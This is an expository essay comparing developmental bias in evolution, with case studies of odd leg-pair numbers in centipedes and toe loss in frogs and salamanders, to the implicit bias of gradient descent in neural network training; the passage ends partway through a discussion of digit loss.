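# Developmental Bias as a Directing Force in Evolution and in Neural Network Training

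## Restriction and direction as two accounts of the same process

Developmental bias is the tendency of an organism's development to produce some variants more readily than others, before natural selection acts on them. Biologists began studying it in earnest around 1980, mostly under the name of developmental constraint and as a limit on what selection can achieve. Some, notably Wallace Arthur and later Tobias Uller, came to argue that it also helps set the direction evolution takes. A similar question arises in machine learning. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections, and a large network can usually fit its training data in a vast number of ways. Gradient descent reaches some of these far more readily than others, a tendency researchers call implicit bias.

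A restriction account of a process rules out some outcomes but leaves open how often the rest occur. A direction account ranks the possible outcomes by how readily the process produces or reaches them. Sometimes the accounts differ only in emphasis, but in other cases they lead to different expectations about experimental results.

### How development supplies the variants

A phenotype is an organism's observable form or traits, as opposed to its genes. An animal begins as a single cell, and its form arises as cells divide, move, push on one another and exchange chemical signals. A mutation can change the shape of a limb only by changing how cells do these things. According to Salazar-Ciudad (2021), in *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?*, mutation and recombination (the reshuffling of parental genes) determine what varies among genes, and development determines which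 differences in form follow. So mutations can be random even when the resulting phenotypes are not. Brigandt, in *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, traces this idea to a 1982 paper by George Oster and Pere Alberch, in which random genetic change leads to non-random phenotypic change, followed by selection.

In *How many processes are responsible for phenotypic evolution?*, Fusco (2001) classes selection, along with random drift (chance changes in how common a type is), as a form of sorting. Sorting can make a type more common or eliminate it, but it cannot introduce a type that was absent. Selection can still change a population greatly over many generations, provided a suitable variant arises at each step.

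Salazar-Ciudad gives the example of an animal for which long, thin limbs would be best, but whose development cannot produce limbs that are both very long and very thin. The population may then evolve limbs that are long but not so thin, or thin but not so long. Selection acts throughout, but it would be enough to predict the result only if variation were isotropic, meaning equally likely in every direction. Biologists rarely stated this assumption, but Salazar-Ciudad argues that anyone who treats selection as the only important influence on the direction of evolution needs it.

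One reply is that breeders can change almost any trait they choose, so variation must be abundant. This is a good argument against the view that development often stops selection altogether. It doesn't settle the limb case, because selection may be able to change length and thickness separately without being able to produce the combination in question.

Alberch looked for evidence in malformed animals. Two-headed vertebrates occasionally appear, but three-headed ones seemingly never do. Neither form is an adaptation, so Alberch attributed the difference to how heads develop. But Cao, Garai and colleagues (2024), in *The logic of monsters*, point out that people can only record malformed animals that survive long enough to be seen. Some of the missing forms may arise and die as early embryos, which would make their absence a result of selection during development. A gap among observed forms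 is therefore weak evidence about what development can produce.

### Constraint in a negative and a positive sense

In 1985 John Maynard Smith and eight colleagues, including Alberch, published what became the consensus definition of a developmental constraint. As Cao and colleagues quote it, a constraint is either a "bias on the production of variant phenotypes" or a limit on how much phenotypes can vary, and it results from the make-up or dynamics of the developmental system. Because the definition includes bias as well as limitation, a variant that development rarely produces is as much evidence of constraint as one it cannot produce.

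The 1985 group was much more careful about drawing conclusions about evolution. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*, a later review, quotes their advice to use "extreme caution" before attributing evolutionary trends to constraints. Many evolutionary biologists later treated constraint and selection as opposing forces, with selection the stronger. Brigandt thinks this picture leaves out much of the 1980s research, which also aimed to explain how development makes new forms possible.

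The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wanted the positive sense of "constraint" recognised. In 2002 he described constraints as "directing causes of particular evolutionary changes" (quoted in Tahar 2022, *Biological constraints as norms in evolution*). He defended the word by noting that people used to say "I feel constrained to speak" when they felt compelled to. Arthur was not persuaded, and says in the interview *Developmental bias* (Arthur and Falkenberg) that a usage that died out a couple of centuries ago is unlikely to return. He also recalls coining "developmental drive" for the positive side. "Developmental bias" has since become the usual term for both senses. According to the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis' *Workshop report* on a meeting that Uller helped to organise, biologists adopted it to make clear that development can facilitate evolution as well as limit it.

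The difference between restriction and direction is more than wording. Fusco correctly observes that if development produces fewer of some phenotypes, it must produce relatively more of the others, so every negative bias is also a positive one. But a pure restriction leaves the remaining phenotypes in the same proportions to one another. Suppose development produces four variants, each in a quarter of cases, and then loses the ability to make one of them. The other three each rise to a third of cases, and they remain equally common. Now suppose instead that the four variants occur in 70, 20, 9 and 1 per cent of cases. Only a direction account covers this second case, in which every variant is possible but the first is available to selection seventy times as often as the last.

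Salazar-Ciudad makes a more basic objection to the word "bias". In statistics, a bias is a departure from an expected value, which here would be isotropic variation. Nobody has proposed how development could vary a form equally in all directions, so there is no reason to expect isotropic variation or to describe real development as a departure from it. Cao and colleagues similarly argue that no limb could be unconstrained by the mechanisms that grow limbs, because those mechanisms are how limbs come about. This seems correct, but it only counts against measuring bias as a distance from isotropy. One can still compare outcomes with each other and find that variant A arises ten times as often as variant B, without imagining an animal that doesn't develop.

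### Gradient descent and implicit bias

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Training begins from random parameters and a set of examples, such as photographs with the correct label for each. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. At each step a computer works out the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

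θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η is the step size. Engineers usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, a variant called stochastic gradient descent.

A model with more parameters than data points can often fit the same data in many different ways. Exactly one polynomial of degree four or less passes through five points at different horizontal positions, because such a polynomial has five coefficients and the points supply five equations. A polynomial of degree eight has nine coefficients, so infinitely many such curves pass through all five points, and they can differ widely between the points. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes that practical neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, which makes them like the degree-eight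 polynomial. Many parameter settings bring the training loss close to zero, but most of them generalize badly, meaning that they do poorly on data outside the training set.

Trained networks nevertheless tend to generalize well. An explicit penalty, for instance on large parameters, can make the loss favor some solutions over others, but networks often generalize well without one. Most researchers therefore suspect that the training procedure is responsible. The procedure's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well, even though the loss doesn't favor them.

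In simple models, mathematicians can describe the implicit bias of gradient descent exactly. For linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, Vardi reports that gradient descent ends at the perfect fit nearest to its starting point in straight-line distance. In networks with non-linear parts, an implicit bias can exist without having a simple description. Mathematicians have proved that even for a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common type of unit, no informative formula in the parameters identifies the solution gradient descent will reach.

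### Restriction bias and preference bias

The two accounts correspond to a distinction in Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) between restriction bias, which limits the solutions a learner can represent, and preference bias, which ranks the solutions it can represent.

The book's example of restriction is a program that learns on which days a person will enjoy a sport. It can describe those days only as a list of conditions that must all hold, such as sunny and warm, so it cannot express "sunny or cloudy", however many cloudy days the person enjoys. The book contrasts this with ID3, a program that builds decision trees, which are branching series of questions about the input. Decision trees can represent any rule needed to fit the data, so ID3 excludes nothing in advance. It searches from simple trees towards complex ones and stops when a tree fits the data, so it tends to return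 short trees. Riddle (1999), in lecture notes on the book, adds a learner with both kinds of bias. It can represent only linear functions, and its method of adjusting the parameters ranks the functions within that set.

Neural networks also have both restriction and direction, and it takes some care to tell which one explains a given result. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why a 2017 experiment speaks against one restriction account, which holds that gradient descent can in practice reach only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions a network could represent. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones and trained ordinary networks on the result. If training could reach only simple functions, the networks should have failed to fit the random labels, but they fitted them almost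 perfectly. The same kinds of network did well on new images when trained on the true labels. Training can evidently reach solutions that are useless on new data, so limits on what it can reach cannot alone explain why training on real labels finds better ones.

Gradient descent imposes at least one restriction, which comes from the step size, η. Take a loss with a single parameter x and a minimum at zero, L = ½λx², where λ is the curvature, or sharpness. The gradient is λx, so each step multiplies x by (1 − ηλ). If λ is greater than 2/η, that factor is below −1, and x jumps back and forth across the minimum, landing further away each time. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle in any minimum with a sharpness above 20. Vardi gives the same bound for many parameters, with λ replaced by the curvature in the sharpest direction. But different parameter settings can compute the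 same function, and one may be in a sharp minimum while another is in a flat one. Ruling out one parameter setting therefore doesn't necessarily rule out the function it computes, much as losing one genetic route to a phenotype doesn't necessarily make the phenotype impossible.

### Where the parallel is loose

Evolution happens in populations, where many variants coexist and selection changes their proportions. A training run usually changes the parameters of a single network step by step, with no competing variants.

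A more serious difference is that mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful, and adaptation comes mostly from the selection that follows. A gradient step is calculated from the error and already points towards improvement, so training has no separate supply of variants that one could examine before anything like selection has acted.

Something like development enters the gradient calculation. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product, ∇L = Jᵀg. The vector g measures how the loss changes with each of the network's outputs. The matrix J measures how each output changes with each parameter, and depends on the network's design and current state. After one small step the outputs move by roughly −ηJJᵀg. If JJᵀ were the same in every direction, the outputs would move in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, which is the nearest thing in training to selection acting on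 isotropic variation. In real networks, the outputs move more readily in some directions than in others. So g corresponds roughly to selection and J to development, but a biologist can study the two one after the other, while a gradient step depends on their product.

Development also evolves. Cao and colleagues stress that the variants a species can produce today depend partly on past selection, so selection and the supply of variants influence each other over long periods. In an ordinary training run, by contrast, the engineer fixes the network's design and update rule beforehand. Engineers can also repeat a run a thousand times from new random starts, while biologists must rely on related lineages, which share ancestors and are not fully independent repeats.

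### Five tests

A restriction account that only rules out some outcomes is hard to refute, because it doesn't predict anything about the outcomes it permits. The version worth testing adds that selection or the training data alone decides among the permitted outcomes. Ramsey and Villegas (2024), in *Developmental Channeling and Evolutionary Dappling*, use chess as a comparison. If White could open a game by moving any piece to any empty square, there would be 512 first moves, but the rules restrict White to 20. If two players then picked legal moves at random, some positions would come up far more often than others because many sequences of moves lead to them, even though the rules also permit the rarer positions.

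The two accounts can come apart on five questions.

1. Are the possible outcomes unequally frequent? Direction requires that they are, even before selection acts or when several solutions fit the data equally well. A biologist can induce mutations and count the resulting phenotypes; an engineer can train many networks and count the resulting functions. The answer depends somewhat on what counts as one outcome. Grouping limbs by the centimetre gives different frequencies from grouping them by the millimetre, so the finding is most convincing when it survives a change of grouping.

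2. Does stronger selection, or more data, reach a disfavoured outcome? If the outcome is merely rare, a harder or longer push should eventually get there. If it is impossible, no push will. Success is informative, and the random-label experiment is a success of this kind. Failure is less so, since twenty generations of breeding cannot distinguish a variant that never arises from one that arises once in a million births.

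3. Does a different starting point change the favoured outcome? In linear regression it does, because the end point is the perfect fit nearest to the start, and every other perfect fit stays available. Such a result supports direction. The opposite result does not refute it. For certain classification problems Vardi describes proofs that gradient descent, given unlimited time, approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes from any start. Biology has a similar contrast. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, a study of the shapes of RNA molecules, suggests that a second run of evolution might settle on a different number of digits for land vertebrates but would produce the same spectrum of RNA shapes. There is a confounding case too: if selection favours two separate forms, the starting point can decide between them even when variation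 is isotropic.

4. Is change faster in favoured directions? Under equal selection, the restriction account gives no reason for one permitted direction to outpace another. Gradient descent shows how a difference in speed can arise where nothing is forbidden. With a step size of 0.1, a parameter along which the loss has curvature 5 covers half its remaining distance to the minimum at every step, while one with curvature 0.5 covers a twentieth. Both arrive in the end, but a run that stops early has mostly made the first change. In living populations the evidence is harder to read, because past selection may have increased the variation in exactly the directions in which the population now evolves quickly.

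5. Do independent lineages or training runs repeat an outcome when others are equally good? Repetition looks like strong evidence of direction, and on its own it decides little, because a small permitted set also produces it. Suppose development allows only two outcomes, equally likely. Two independent lineages will then match half the time. Suppose instead that it allows a hundred, of which one arises in 70 per cent of cases and the other 99 share the rest equally. Two lineages will match about 49 per cent of the time. A biologist who had only the rate of matches could hardly tell these cases apart, though the first is pure restriction and the second is mostly direction. Counting the outcomes in a larger sample would separate them quickly, since in the second case about three lineages in ten would show one of the 99 rarer forms.

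## Arthur's developmental drive and the odd leg numbers of centipedes

Between 2001 and 2004, the zoologist Wallace Arthur argued in several papers and a book that developmental bias helps direct evolution. Few biologists dispute that this bias exists, but many doubt that it influences the direction of evolution. Arthur's favourite example is a group of centipedes that nearly always have an odd number of pairs of legs.

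### Reprogramming, drive and constraint

In *Biased Embryos and Evolution*, Arthur (2004) argues that an organism is a whole life cycle, and the adult is one stage of it. He illustrates this by describing a horse as a microscopic parasite of a few hundred cells, which fits an early horse embryo. If horses evolve longer legs, something must have changed earlier, in the way embryos or foals grow.

In *Developmental drive*, Arthur (2001) calls a change in a lineage's usual course of development from one generation to the next developmental reprogramming. It can alter when or where in the embryo a process happens, how much the process makes, or what kind of thing it makes. Reprogramming takes place in the organism, whereas mutation acts on genes and selection acts on populations. Arthur thought evolutionary theory had neglected it.

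Some kinds of reprogramming may be more likely than others. Arthur calls a bias in favour of certain changes "drive" and a bias against others "constraint". His use of "constraint" is narrower than the 1985 definition, which covered any bias.

The 2001 paper gives "a simple logical argument" that drive and constraint should both be common, and that equally probable change in all directions should be rare. One way to illustrate this is with three possible changes, whose probabilities are equal in only one case, a third each, and unequal in infinitely many others. A die's faces have equal chances because they are symmetrical. An embryo has no such symmetry between, say, growing a longer limb and growing an extra toe, so exactly equal probabilities would be a coincidence.

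This argument makes a persuasive case that bias is likely almost everywhere, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Probabilities of 34, 33 and 33 per cent are unequal, yet such a small difference could hardly steer evolution. Arthur notes that even neo-Darwinians, who explain adaptation mainly by selection on genetic variation, seem to accept that drive and constraint are common. The controversial claim is that they powerfully influence the direction of evolution.

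### How bias and selection might set a direction together

Early neo-Darwinians emphatically rejected that claim, according to Arthur (2002) in *The interaction between developmental bias and natural selection*. Arthur himself proposes that developmental bias and natural selection interact to determine the direction of evolution, and that neither determines it alone. He traces the disagreement to Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. Darwin emphasised that characters vary together, so that a change in one tends to bring changes in others. Wallace emphasised that they vary independently, which would let selection adjust each one separately.

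Population genetics provides a simple explanation of how bias and selection can both matter. Most new variants, including useful ones, disappear by chance while they are still rare. If a useful variant's advantage is small, its chance of avoiding this is roughly proportional to that advantage. So the rate at which a useful variant becomes established is roughly proportional to how often it arises multiplied by how much it helps. Suppose development produces variant A ten times as often as variant B, but B is three times as advantageous. A will become established first in about 10 cases out of 13. If B is twenty times as advantageous, it will become established first in about two cases out of three.

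Developmental bias can direct evolution this way only when useful variants are scarce. If a population already contains plenty of both A and B, then B will outcompete A, and it hardly matters how often development produces each of them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether populations usually have the variants they need or must wait for them to arise. A biologist could accept all of Arthur's claims about reprogramming and still think that bias rarely affects the outcome.

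Arthur thinks it often does. In the 2004 book, he discusses the biologist Leigh Van Valen's remark that evolution is "the control of development by ecology", meaning that the environment shapes life cycles through natural selection. Arthur accepts this as part of the truth, but thinks that combining developmental and evolutionary biology also reveals something about direction that neither field reveals alone. He also calls the internal side of evolution "an equal partner rather than a bit-part player", and stands by the phrase in the Arthur and Falkenberg interview some 14 years later. It is unclear what would make two such different causes equal. *What determines the direction of evolutionary change*, a conference abstract by Arthur, is easier to assess. It lists natural selection, historical contingency (the accidents of a lineage's past) and the structure of variation in development.

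Arthur wanted a positive word partly for tactical reasons. He tells Falkenberg that "natural selection" sounds positive, so anyone who defends "developmental constraint" against it starts at a disadvantage. He compares this with Thomas Henry Huxley, who felt at a disadvantage in arguments about God until he invented the word "agnosticism" for his position. Arthur also wanted a word for the changes that development makes especially easy, which had no obvious name while the whole subject was called "constraint". He calls the whole subject "developmental bias" and divides it into "constraint" and "drive".

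### The missing even numbers

There are about 3,000 to 4,000 species of centipede, and the largest group is the geophilomorphs, which are long, thin and live in soil. They have from 27 (some sources give 29) to 191 pairs of legs, but no species has an even number of pairs. Other centipedes also have odd numbers of pairs but vary much less, with adults typically having 15, 21 or 23.

Natural selection could in principle explain this, if centipedes with 48 or 50 pairs of legs did badly while those with 49 or 51 did well. Arthur tells Falkenberg that this makes little sense. The centipedes' relatives give him some support, because an even number of leg pairs doesn't generally seem to be a handicap for them. Fusco, in *Trunk segment numbers and sequential segmentation in myriapods* (2005), reports that symphylans, which are small soil animals, normally have 12 pairs of legs, and that females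 of some millipedes have 54. In another group of millipedes certain numbers are also missing, but the missing numbers are even in some species and odd in others. These animals are built differently from centipedes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The simplest null model treats each species as a separate coin toss, equally likely to have an odd or an even number of leg pairs. On that model, the chance that 3,000 species would all have odd numbers is about 10⁻⁹⁰⁰.

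But species share ancestors, so their leg numbers are not independent evidence. Fusco notes that tens of species in the genus *Mecistocephalus* have exactly 49 or 51 pairs of legs, with 49 much more common. If an ancestor had 49 pairs and most of its descendants kept that number, those descendants together count as one piece of evidence. It would be better to count only the times the number changed to another odd value. Increases and decreases both seem to have been fairly frequent, but in 2005 the family tree of centipedes and their relatives was too uncertain to map them.

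Shared ancestry makes a figure like 10⁻⁹⁰⁰ meaningless, but even a few independent changes would be evidence against odd and even numbers being equally likely. Under the coin-toss model, the probability that ten independent changes would all land on odd numbers is about one in a thousand, and for twenty it is about one in a million. Rejecting that model doesn't identify the cause, because selection against even numbers would produce the same chart.

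### How embryos make segments in pairs

Each leg-bearing segment of a centipede's trunk carries one pair of legs. The odd numbers of leg pairs led biologists to suspect that the embryo first makes units two segments long and then divides them, so that the number of pairs would change by two at a time. Earlier studies had found no trace of such a stage.

Chipman, Arthur and Akam (2004), in *A double segment periodicity underlies segment generation in centipede development*, studied *Strigamia maritima*, a geophilomorph centipede that lives on the seashore. They followed the activity of two genes that mark early steps in segment formation, a relative of the fruit-fly gene *odd-skipped* and a version of the gene *caudal*. They found that the early pattern of activity repeats once for every two segments of the finished animal.

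Segments that form in pairs should give an even number of leg pairs, but the count is odd because zoologists leave out the venom claws. Every centipede has a pair of these claws on the first segment behind the head. Gene activity indicates that they are modified walking legs, as Arthur explains to Falkenberg. A centipede with 49 pairs of walking legs therefore has 50 pairs of limbs including the claws, which makes 25 double units.

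Later work showed that this explanation is incomplete. In *An analysis of segmentation dynamics throughout embryogenesis in the centipede Strigamia maritima*, Brena and Akam (2013) tracked two further genes, *even-skipped* and *Delta*, in the same species. Cells near the rear of the embryo switch these genes on and off in cycles. Each cycle leaves behind a ring of gene activity, and the *even-skipped* rings correspond to every second segment (24, 26, 28 and so on). New stripes then appear between the rings, so that the pattern repeats once per segment. A new leg-bearing segment becomes visible about every 3.2 hours until there are around 39. At about the time the 39th segment is patterned, the two-segment cycle seems to stop, and the embryo forms the last ten or so segments one at a time.

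If those last segments form one at a time, an embryo should be able to stop at either an odd or an even total, so pairing earlier in the trunk cannot by itself guarantee an odd one. Perhaps individuals of a species differ in how many double cycles they go through and then always add the same number of single segments. That would preserve the odd-number rule, but another mechanism would have to fix the number of single segments.

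Other evidence still suggests that segment number changes in steps of two. Female geophilomorphs usually have two more leg-bearing segments than males of the same population. In most geophilomorph species, the total varies among individuals but stays odd. If the total were set only by counting segments, errors of one should be at least as common as errors of two. So whatever keeps the number odd seems to be separate from whatever sets the total.

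### Three males with eighty pairs of legs

The best test of the rule comes from an isolated population of another geophilomorph, *Stigmatogaster subterranea*, in a park in Poznań, Poland. *Trunk anomalies in the centipede Stigmatogaster subterranea provide insight into late-embryonic segmentation* (Leśniewska, Bonato and colleagues, 2009) covers 809 animals from 1991 to 2007. Males without trunk anomalies had between 75 and 83 pairs of legs and females between 77 and 85, always an odd number, but three adult males with anomalies had 80 pairs.

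One of the three had a trunk that looked regular throughout, which Leśniewska and colleagues describe as the first reliable record of its kind. The other two had a defect at the 78th leg-bearing segment. One had two legs on the left side there instead of one, and the other had a furrow in the underside plate that may mark off part of an extra segment. Older publications report many even numbers, but these often came from leaving out the peculiar last pair of legs, miscounting, or misprints.

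The Poznań figures avoid the problem of shared ancestry between species. All 809 animals belong to one population, but each embryo made its own segments, so the sample directly tests what this population's development produces. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, the chance of three or fewer animals having an even number would be far below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

Because of the three males, Leśniewska and colleagues move even numbers from the "forbidden phenotypes" to the "highly improbable" ones. A strict restriction account would have excluded 80. They suggest that one of the early double units failed to split, which would leave an embryo on its way to 81 pairs of legs with 80.

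The regular male with 80 pairs is an exception, but in one respect it strengthens the case for a developmental explanation, because it survived to adulthood. Arthur distinguishes between development being unable to produce a variant and internal selection, in which a variant dies or does badly in any environment because its parts don't work well together. Internal selection would explain the missing even numbers if every even-numbered embryo died early, but at least this one did not. The sample still leaves out any animals that died early, as Alberch's sample of malformed animals does, so even numbers could be more common among embryos than three in 809.

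About 6 per cent of the animals in this population had trunk anomalies, a higher rate than any previously reported in centipedes. The soil seemed normal, and nine other centipede species at the site had nothing comparable, so one in 270 may be a poor estimate of how often other species produce even numbers. And if the three males' even numbers were accidents of development that their offspring would not inherit, selection could not make even numbers common in the lineage, however useful they might be.

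### "No even numbers" and "driven to odd numbers"

Arthur tells Falkenberg that "it's the same" whether one sees the pattern as a constraint against even numbers or a drive into odd ones. This must be true of the frequencies, because every whole number is either odd or even. If 99.6 per cent of animals have odd numbers, the other 0.4 per cent have even ones. The label also depends on what one counts, since a zoologist who included the venom claws would find a drive to even numbers in the same animals.

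"No even numbers" and "driven to odd numbers" can describe different mechanisms. The first phrase would fit a hypothetical centipede species whose embryos form segments singly and stop at odd and even totals equally often, after which every embryo with an even total dies. The second would fit a species whose embryos form segments in pairs and nearly always arrive at an odd number. Adults of the two species would have the same leg numbers, but the first species would lose half of each brood, which a biologist could detect by counting segments in early embryos. The gene activity in *Strigamia* looks much more like the second mechanism, though the segments that form singly leave part of the process unexplained.

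A bias towards odd numbers of leg-bearing segments doesn't favour 51 over 49, or an increase over a decrease, so other causes must account for those differences. *Variable segment number in centipedes* (Arthur, 1999) compares the amount of variation in different geophilomorph species and suggests that selection may act on segment number. Within geophilomorph species, the number tends to fall with increasing latitude, and *How does arthropod segment number evolve?* (Arthur and Chipman, 2005) gives indirect evidence that environmental conditions such as temperature directly affect segmentation. Species with more northern ranges also typically have fewer segments, and differences between species must be heritable. Arthur and Chipman therefore propose that selection acts on reaction norms, the ways in which a given genetic make-up responds to different environments.

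So the rule affects the size of the steps, and something else determines whether a lineage gains or loses legs. This makes the centipedes a weaker case for direction than they seem from the startling probabilities. There are 83 odd numbers from 27 to 191, so if selection favoured exactly 80 pairs of legs, a population could still evolve 79 or 81, and one pair would probably make little difference. An almost absolute bias can therefore barely deflect evolution, though even a milder one could matter a great deal if the disfavoured variant were the only good solution. Arthur calls the centipedes a particularly clear but rather unusual example of developmental bias.

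### The baseline problem

With more than two variants, it is less obvious which ones development is biased towards. Fusco observed that every negative bias is also a positive one, but this doesn't settle which baseline to measure bias against. Suppose a species produces variants A, B and C in 60, 30 and 10 per cent of cases. The table compares these figures with two possible baselines, equal chances and the frequencies in an imagined ancestor.

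| Variant | Frequency | Equal chances | Difference | Ancestor | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 60% | 33.3% | +26.7 | 70% | −10 |
| B | 30% | 33.3% | −3.3 | 20% | +10 |
| C | 10% | 33.3% | −23.3 | 10% | 0 |

The differences from either baseline add up to zero. The same animals show a drive towards A and a slight constraint on B when compared with equal chances, but a constraint on A and a drive towards B when compared with the ancestor.

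Using equal chances as the baseline doesn't remove the difficulty. If a biologist notices that A is really two forms, each arising in 30 per cent of cases, there are now four variants instead of three. Equal chances then means 25 per cent each, not a third. B, still at 30 per cent, has gone from slightly disfavoured to slightly favoured, although its development hasn't changed. Whatever the baseline, the two forms of A together arise twice as often as B, and B arises three times as often as C. Those ratios are also what matters for selection, since they determine how often each variant is available.

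Salazar-Ciudad supports his objection to the equal baseline with a simulated embryo, which shows how few directions of variation a simple mechanism allows. The embryo starts as a flat sheet of cells. Cells along one edge release a signal that weakens with distance, and the cells that receive it contract at one end, so the sheet curls most strongly near that edge. Mutations that strengthen or weaken these interactions can change how much the sheet curls or how quickly the curl fades with distance, but they cannot make the curl stronger further from the edge. That would take many mutations that rewire the network of interactions.

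Equal variation in every direction would require an enormously complex mechanism. Salazar-Ciudad adds that the word "drive" doesn't help, because a departure can be positive or negative only relative to a zero. He would rather describe a developmental mechanism by its variational properties: the set of forms it produces when mutations change the strength of its interactions or when the environment changes. He cites the palaeontologist David Raup's work on mollusc shells as a similar approach. Raup used a simple model of growth to work out which shells should be possible, and then asked why some of them don't occur in nature. If the model is right, development cannot be the reason, because molluscs could grow the missing shells.

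For centipedes, this changes which observation needs explaining. It is surprising that nearly all the numbers are odd if we expect odd and even numbers equally often, but once we know that most segments form in pairs, the three males with 80 are more surprising. The frequencies are unchanged, but they show hardly any bias relative to what we would expect from segments forming in pairs.

The objection is a good reason not to treat equal variation as what would happen without development. But the equal baseline still has one legitimate use, which is to test the claim that selection alone determines the direction of evolution. That claim depends on equal variation, so comparing real variation with the baseline is a fair test, even if nobody expects the claim to pass.

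The philosopher Ingo Brigandt defends "bias" on different grounds. He argues that a scientific term can be worth keeping for the questions it leads people to investigate, and this one leads biologists to study how development generates variation and makes some of it more likely. They can use the term this way without treating equal variation as a realistic expectation. Salazar-Ciudad wants much the same research, but worries that talk of bias keeps people asking whether development matters to evolution when they should be asking how. Biologists can satisfy most of the demands on both sides by reporting how often each variant arises and naming their baseline when they speak of a bias.

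Arthur has since become less sure of his scheme. Falkenberg asks him about research on mammalian teeth in which development seems to mark out some paths for evolution as well as closing others off. Arthur replies that he originally thought of drive as the opposite of constraint, but no longer thinks it is so straightforward. He thinks a simple division between possible and impossible leaves out too much, because development can also change how much variation occurs in one dimension relative to another. He suggests studying what happens in development, in the hope that better terms will come out of it.

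A simple case shows why "drive" and "constraint" no longer work as opposites. Suppose an animal's leg length varies by 10 per cent in either direction and its leg thickness by only 2 per cent. Longer legs are as common as shorter ones, so there is no drive towards either. Thicker and thinner legs both occur, so development doesn't prevent either. Yet if the variation is heritable, the population will usually respond faster to selection on length than to equally strong selection on thickness. Centipedes' odd leg numbers could not reveal this kind of bias, because a number can only be odd or even.

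## Experiments on lost digits in amphibians and eyespots in butterflies

Centipede leg numbers show what undisturbed development produces. In the early 1980s, Pere Alberch and Emily Gale deliberately slowed the growth of feet in young frogs and salamanders and recorded which toes failed to appear. About twenty years later, Patrícia Beldade, Cerisse Allen and colleagues bred butterflies to try to change their wing markings in directions that development seemed to disfavour. The amphibian work compares developmental tendencies with what happened in evolution, and the butterfly work tests how far selection can push against such a tendency.

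### Which toe a smaller foot loses

Frogs and salamanders descend from ancestors with five toes on each hind foot, and some species in both groups have lost one or more. According to Nuño de la Rosa and Müller (2024), in *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch’s ideas*, frogs lose the first toe, in the position of the human big toe. Salamanders lose the fifth and fourth toes, on the other side of the foot.

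Alberch and Gale worked with the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and the axolotl, a salamander. A limb begins as a small bud of unspecialised cells. The drug colchicine stops cells from dividing, so a treated bud grows into a smaller foot. Sánchez Arteaga (2024) describes the procedure in *“The Logic of Monsters:” Pere Alberch and the Evolutionary Significance of Experimental Teratology*. Alberch and Gale anaesthetised each larva, pricked the left limb bud in four places to let the drug in, and covered it for 25 minutes with filter paper soaked in colchicine. As a control, they repeated the procedure on the right side with a salt solution instead of the drug, so needle damage could not explain a difference between the two feet.

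In both species, about a third of the treated feet lost a whole toe. The axolotls lost only the fifth toe, while the frogs sometimes lost others but lost the first much more often than any other. Some feet lost single toe bones instead, and Nuño de la Rosa and Müller say that these losses also largely matched the ones in evolution, though less closely than the whole-toe losses did.

Unseen early deaths weakened Alberch's evidence from malformed animals, but they are less of a worry here because more than 90 per cent of the treated animals survived. Even if a tenth of the axolotls had died, and every one of them would have lost a toe other than the fifth, the fifth toe would still account for about three losses in four.

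The explanation seems to be that toes form in a different order in the two groups. *The role of timing in the development and evolution of the limb* (Zhu and Tabin, 2023) explains that in both groups, the first toe to disappear in evolution is the last to form in the embryo. A smaller bud apparently runs short of cells before the last toe can form. Extra toes in cats fit the same account. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller describe mutations that keep cells dividing where the last digits form, and cats with these mutations grow additional toes.

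Later work makes it unlikely that the axolotl result is peculiar to colchicine. *Inhibition of Sonic Hedgehog Signaling Leads to Posterior Digit Loss* (2007) reports that axolotls lost digits from the same side of the limb when a different drug blocked the Hedgehog pathway, a set of signals that cells exchange as the limb grows. *Fgf-signaling is compartmentalized within the mesenchyme and controls proliferation* reports the same effect from blocking another family of signals, called Fgf. The Fgf experiment is the more direct test of the cell-number account because the drug also reduced cell division. Hedgehog signals help give each digit its identity as well as widen the bud, so blocking them might remove those digits for a reason other than reduced cell number.

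### What the match leaves open

In Sánchez Arteaga's reconstruction, Alberch argued that if selection were the main cause of an animal's form, colchicine should have produced a random assortment of deformed feet. Instead, it produced a few regular types. This is good evidence against isotropic variation, but weaker evidence against selection as the main cause of form. Even if damaged limbs fail in regular ways, selection could still have determined which toes were lost in nature.

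The toe that forms last might, for example, also be the one the animal can best do without. Selection and development would then favour the same loss, and the experiment could not separate their effects. It does show that the pattern can be explained without assuming selection against a particular toe, because the pattern appears once the bud is small enough.

Selection is an obvious candidate for what shrinks the bud in nature. *Digits Lost or Gained?* reports that Alberch and Gale noticed that toe loss in salamanders tends to accompany the evolution of very small bodies. If selection favoured a smaller animal, its limb buds might shrink too, and a toe could disappear as a side effect. Selection would have started the change and development would have determined which toe was lost, which is close to the interaction Arthur proposed.

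The number of comparisons is also small. If only the first and fifth toes could be lost, and a coin toss decided between them in each group, experiment and evolution would agree in both groups a quarter of the time. Arthur points out that many lineages have lost toes, and treats these losses as something like repeats of an experiment. They strengthen the evidence for the evolutionary trends, though fairly few salamander species have missing toes. They add less to the comparison with the laboratory experiments, which used only one species of frog and one of salamander.

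Galis, van Alphen and Metz, in *Why Five Fingers?*, defend a rival account in which a digit begins to form and the embryo then destroys it. On their view, species mostly keep five digits because mutations that change the number have harmful side effects. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that Alberch and Gale were explaining why frogs and salamanders lose different toes, and that the order of formation could matter even if a toe disappears after it has started to grow. They seem right that the two accounts mostly answer different questions, but their reply weakens the link with the experiment. If natural losses usually involve destroying a toe that had enough cells to start forming, a shortage of cells in the bud is no longer the obvious cause.

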